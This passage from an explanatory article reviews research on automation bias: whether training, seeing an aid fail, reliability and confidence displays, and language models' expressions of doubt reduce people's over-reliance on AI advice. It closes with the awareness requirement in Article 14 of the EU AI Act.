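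Another comment, apparently by Hullman, proposed treating the effect of a forcing function as a baseline, an estimate of how much people improve just by paying attention. Researchers could then test whether a more elaborate remedy does better. In the meal experiment, wrong advice with an immediate explanation reduced correct choices of what to remove from 49% to 8%, and forcing recovered 19 of those 41 points. Better forcing might recover more, but some of the remaining errors probably have causes other than inattention. In the emissions-checking experiment, for example, workers who did not know the reporting rules would not have learned them by pausing.

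## Training people and showing them how reliable the advice is

Training and displays can tell people when an aid is likely to be wrong, whereas a pause only lets them use what they already know. This information can be as general as a warning that people rely on automation too much, or as specific as a mark beside one doubtful piece of advice. Specific information should help more, because someone who has heard only a general warning still has to work out which advice to check.

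### Teaching people about the two errors

Skitka tested general instruction in the W/PANES experiment that compared 48 two-person student crews with 48 students flying alone. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

The students received one of three kinds of training. In the normal training, they learned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments. A second group learned that they had to check every directive. The third group received the same instruction and a lesson on automation bias that explained omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

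Students who had the lesson made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after normal training and 3.31 after the order alone. They still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Training had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the experiment.

Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with each directive, but this did not reduce either kind of error. The word appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it did not help participants tell them apart.

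The lesson may have reduced only commission errors because a directive prompts people to check, while nothing on the screen does so when the aid misses an event. The students flew straight after the lesson, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. Skitka reported only how the students handled the aid's failures, so the lesson could also have made them slower to accept correct directives.

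A parallel experiment with 48 professional pilots in two-person crews found no significant benefit from training, but with only 24 crews it could have missed a moderate effect. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the research in 2010, concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. The student results fit that conclusion, since the lesson reduced commission errors but fell far short of eliminating them. The warning in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues had even less effect. It increased some kinds of checking but did not improve people's choices.

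### Letting people see the aid fail

Trainers can also let people experience an aid's mistakes. Bahner and colleagues (2008) tested this with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check its diagnosis against other readings before acting on it. During training, some students encountered wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that the aid could be wrong.

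Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked more of the relevant readings, but still not all the ones they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Experiencing missed alarms did not help. As in Skitka's experiment, training seems to help people more with wrong advice than with problems the aid fails to report.

If an aid fails only once in a thousand cases, most trainees will finish a short course without seeing a failure, so the trainer has to stage some. Trainees may then expect far more failures than they will see at work, and spend time checking advice that is almost always right.

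### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

A longer course does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional resources or both. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

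About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The second group's average understates the effect of the errors, because half of its cases had correct recommendations. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group scored about 62% on the cases with errors.

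The trial shows that automation bias persists after training. It does not show that training has no effect, because all of the physicians had taken the course and an untrained group might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether physicians did worse with the flawed recommendations than they would have with none.

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan and colleagues objected that any inaccurate information would have a similar effect. A physician might do just as badly with a wrong laboratory result or a mistaken note from a colleague. The experiment that Sánchez cites supports this objection, because wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Patients would be at risk either way, but if physicians struggle with wrong information from any source, practice in testing a diagnosis against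 the evidence may help them more than lessons about language models.

### Overall reliability and confidence in one case

Even a well-trained person cannot check everything, so knowing which advice most needs checking would help. A reliability display gives only the aid's overall record, such as being right 80% of the time, so it cannot show which pieces of advice are more likely to be wrong. A confidence indicator shows how likely the aid is to be right in each case.

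McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others had a continually updated display of its confidence. Pilots with the updated display had fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

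People may also differ in how they respond to information about reliability. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could change their answer after receiving advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. They called this description "confidence", but it was closer to a rough reliability display because it did not vary with how clear the aircraft was.

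Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. For the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. But the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, so the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others. It was sensible for the cadets to rely more on those advisers, but doing so could not have improved their answers in this experiment.

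The cadets were also less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice. On the easier images where the AI was wrong, the chance of following its advice, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. Cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The model adjusted for practice scores but could not adjust for every difference between the groups.

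Learning more about AI may not always reduce automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn had earlier found that the bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and weaker among those who knew more. If that pattern is causal, a very short course could make some beginners trust AI more.

### Why confidence scores may not improve decisions

A confidence indicator can change which advice people follow without making their decisions any better. Suppose an aid is right in 95% of clear cases and 65% of difficult ones, and the two types are equally common. The invented people below are equally accurate overall when they work alone, but they make their errors in different places:

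| | Clear cases | Difficult cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Anna alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Ben alone | 90% | 60% | 75% |

With a good confidence indicator, Anna can follow the aid in clear cases and use her own judgement in difficult ones, which raises her accuracy to 85%. The cases that are difficult for the aid are also difficult for Ben, so his best policy is to follow it every time, and the indicator cannot raise his accuracy above 80%.

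Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) studied a situation similar to Ben's in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 US census had earned more than $50,000 a year, using details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made their own prediction first, then chose whether to use the AI's. Some saw a message saying how many times out of ten the AI was correct "on individuals similar to this one". These figures were calibrated, meaning they matched how often the AI was actually right.

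Without the message, participants used the AI's predictions about equally often whatever its confidence. With the message, they used them considerably more when confidence was above 80%, but there was little difference between 50% and 80%. So the scores helped people distinguish stronger predictions from weaker ones, but mainly by making them rely more on the strong ones, which reduces under-reliance more than over-reliance.

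Accuracy did not significantly improve. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence. When the AI's low confidence led them to prefer their own answer, that answer was usually no better.

Zhang and colleagues also told some participants the person's marital status, which the AI did not have. This made no significant difference, perhaps because adding marital status barely improved the AI's accuracy (from 83% to 84% in a separate test). In a small follow-up with nine people, a chart showing how each detail contributed to the AI's prediction did not help participants decide when to rely on the AI.

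### How language models express doubt

Most people who use a language model see no confidence score and have to judge how reliable an answer is from its wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that 4% of people relied on an answer introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The figure was 68% for "I would answer it's", which makes no explicit claim of certainty.

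An AI's expressions of doubt can improve people's decisions. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an experiment with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the improvement to less over-reliance on the AI's wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend testing such phrases on users before deploying them widely.

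A model's wording is useful only if it reflects how likely the model is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether it does in experiments with 301 people and three older language models. They measured each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants saw only the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

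The researchers measured two properties of these estimates. The first was calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and weighted each gap by the group's share of answers:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. If 60 answers have 90% confidence but only 80% are right, and the other 40 have 60% confidence and 60% are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

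An aid can have low calibration error and still not help people choose which answers to check. If it is right 80% of the time and shows 80% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but all its answers look equally reliable. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

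The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, or how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, while participants' estimates scored only about 0.6. Participants also had larger calibration errors, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

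In a further experiment, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". They then simulated accurate confidence statements by keeping only the estimates where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Participants' calibration and discrimination improved, but the accuracy of their own answers did not.

Like Ben, these participants had little relevant knowledge. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one, as Kim's participants evidently could for some of the medical questions.

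### When the confidence is wrong

If the displayed confidence is too high, people will probably follow more wrong advice, but they may also follow more right advice, so their accuracy could rise or fall. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which presenting AI systems as more confident than they were made people's final decisions more accurate. This can happen when people give good advice too little weight, because the exaggeration offsets their caution. In Zhang's experiment, for example, participants would have done better by following the AI more often.

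But exaggeration is a poor remedy for automation bias. It removes the signal that should prompt people to check, and it would most harm someone like Anna, who is better than the aid in difficult cases. People who discover the exaggeration may also stop trusting the display.

One way to avoid depending on a model's own confidence is to have other models rate its advice. The team behind the 2025 trial of AI-trained physicians tried this in a second trial, with 72 physicians (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for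 each recommendation. Each rating averaged the ratings of three language models from different families.

The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is better evidence for displays than the income experiment provides, because trained physicians can often work out a correct diagnosis once they doubt the suggested one. The trial did not test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately, so it is unclear which helped. The researchers also planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes that several models share. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would encourage physicians to accept it.

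### Awareness as a legal requirement

Governments have mostly turned to training and awareness. Kahn and colleagues note that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes awareness part of a legal requirement. Under Article 14, providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and law enforcement, must supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Overseers must also be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

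The results for Skitka's students and the physicians in Pakistan suggest that awareness alone is a modest safeguard. Article 14's other requirements allow more specific help, such as a confidence indicator. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, the article also requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people flying alone, but they shared a screen and could each leave the checking to the other, which separate verification makes harder.
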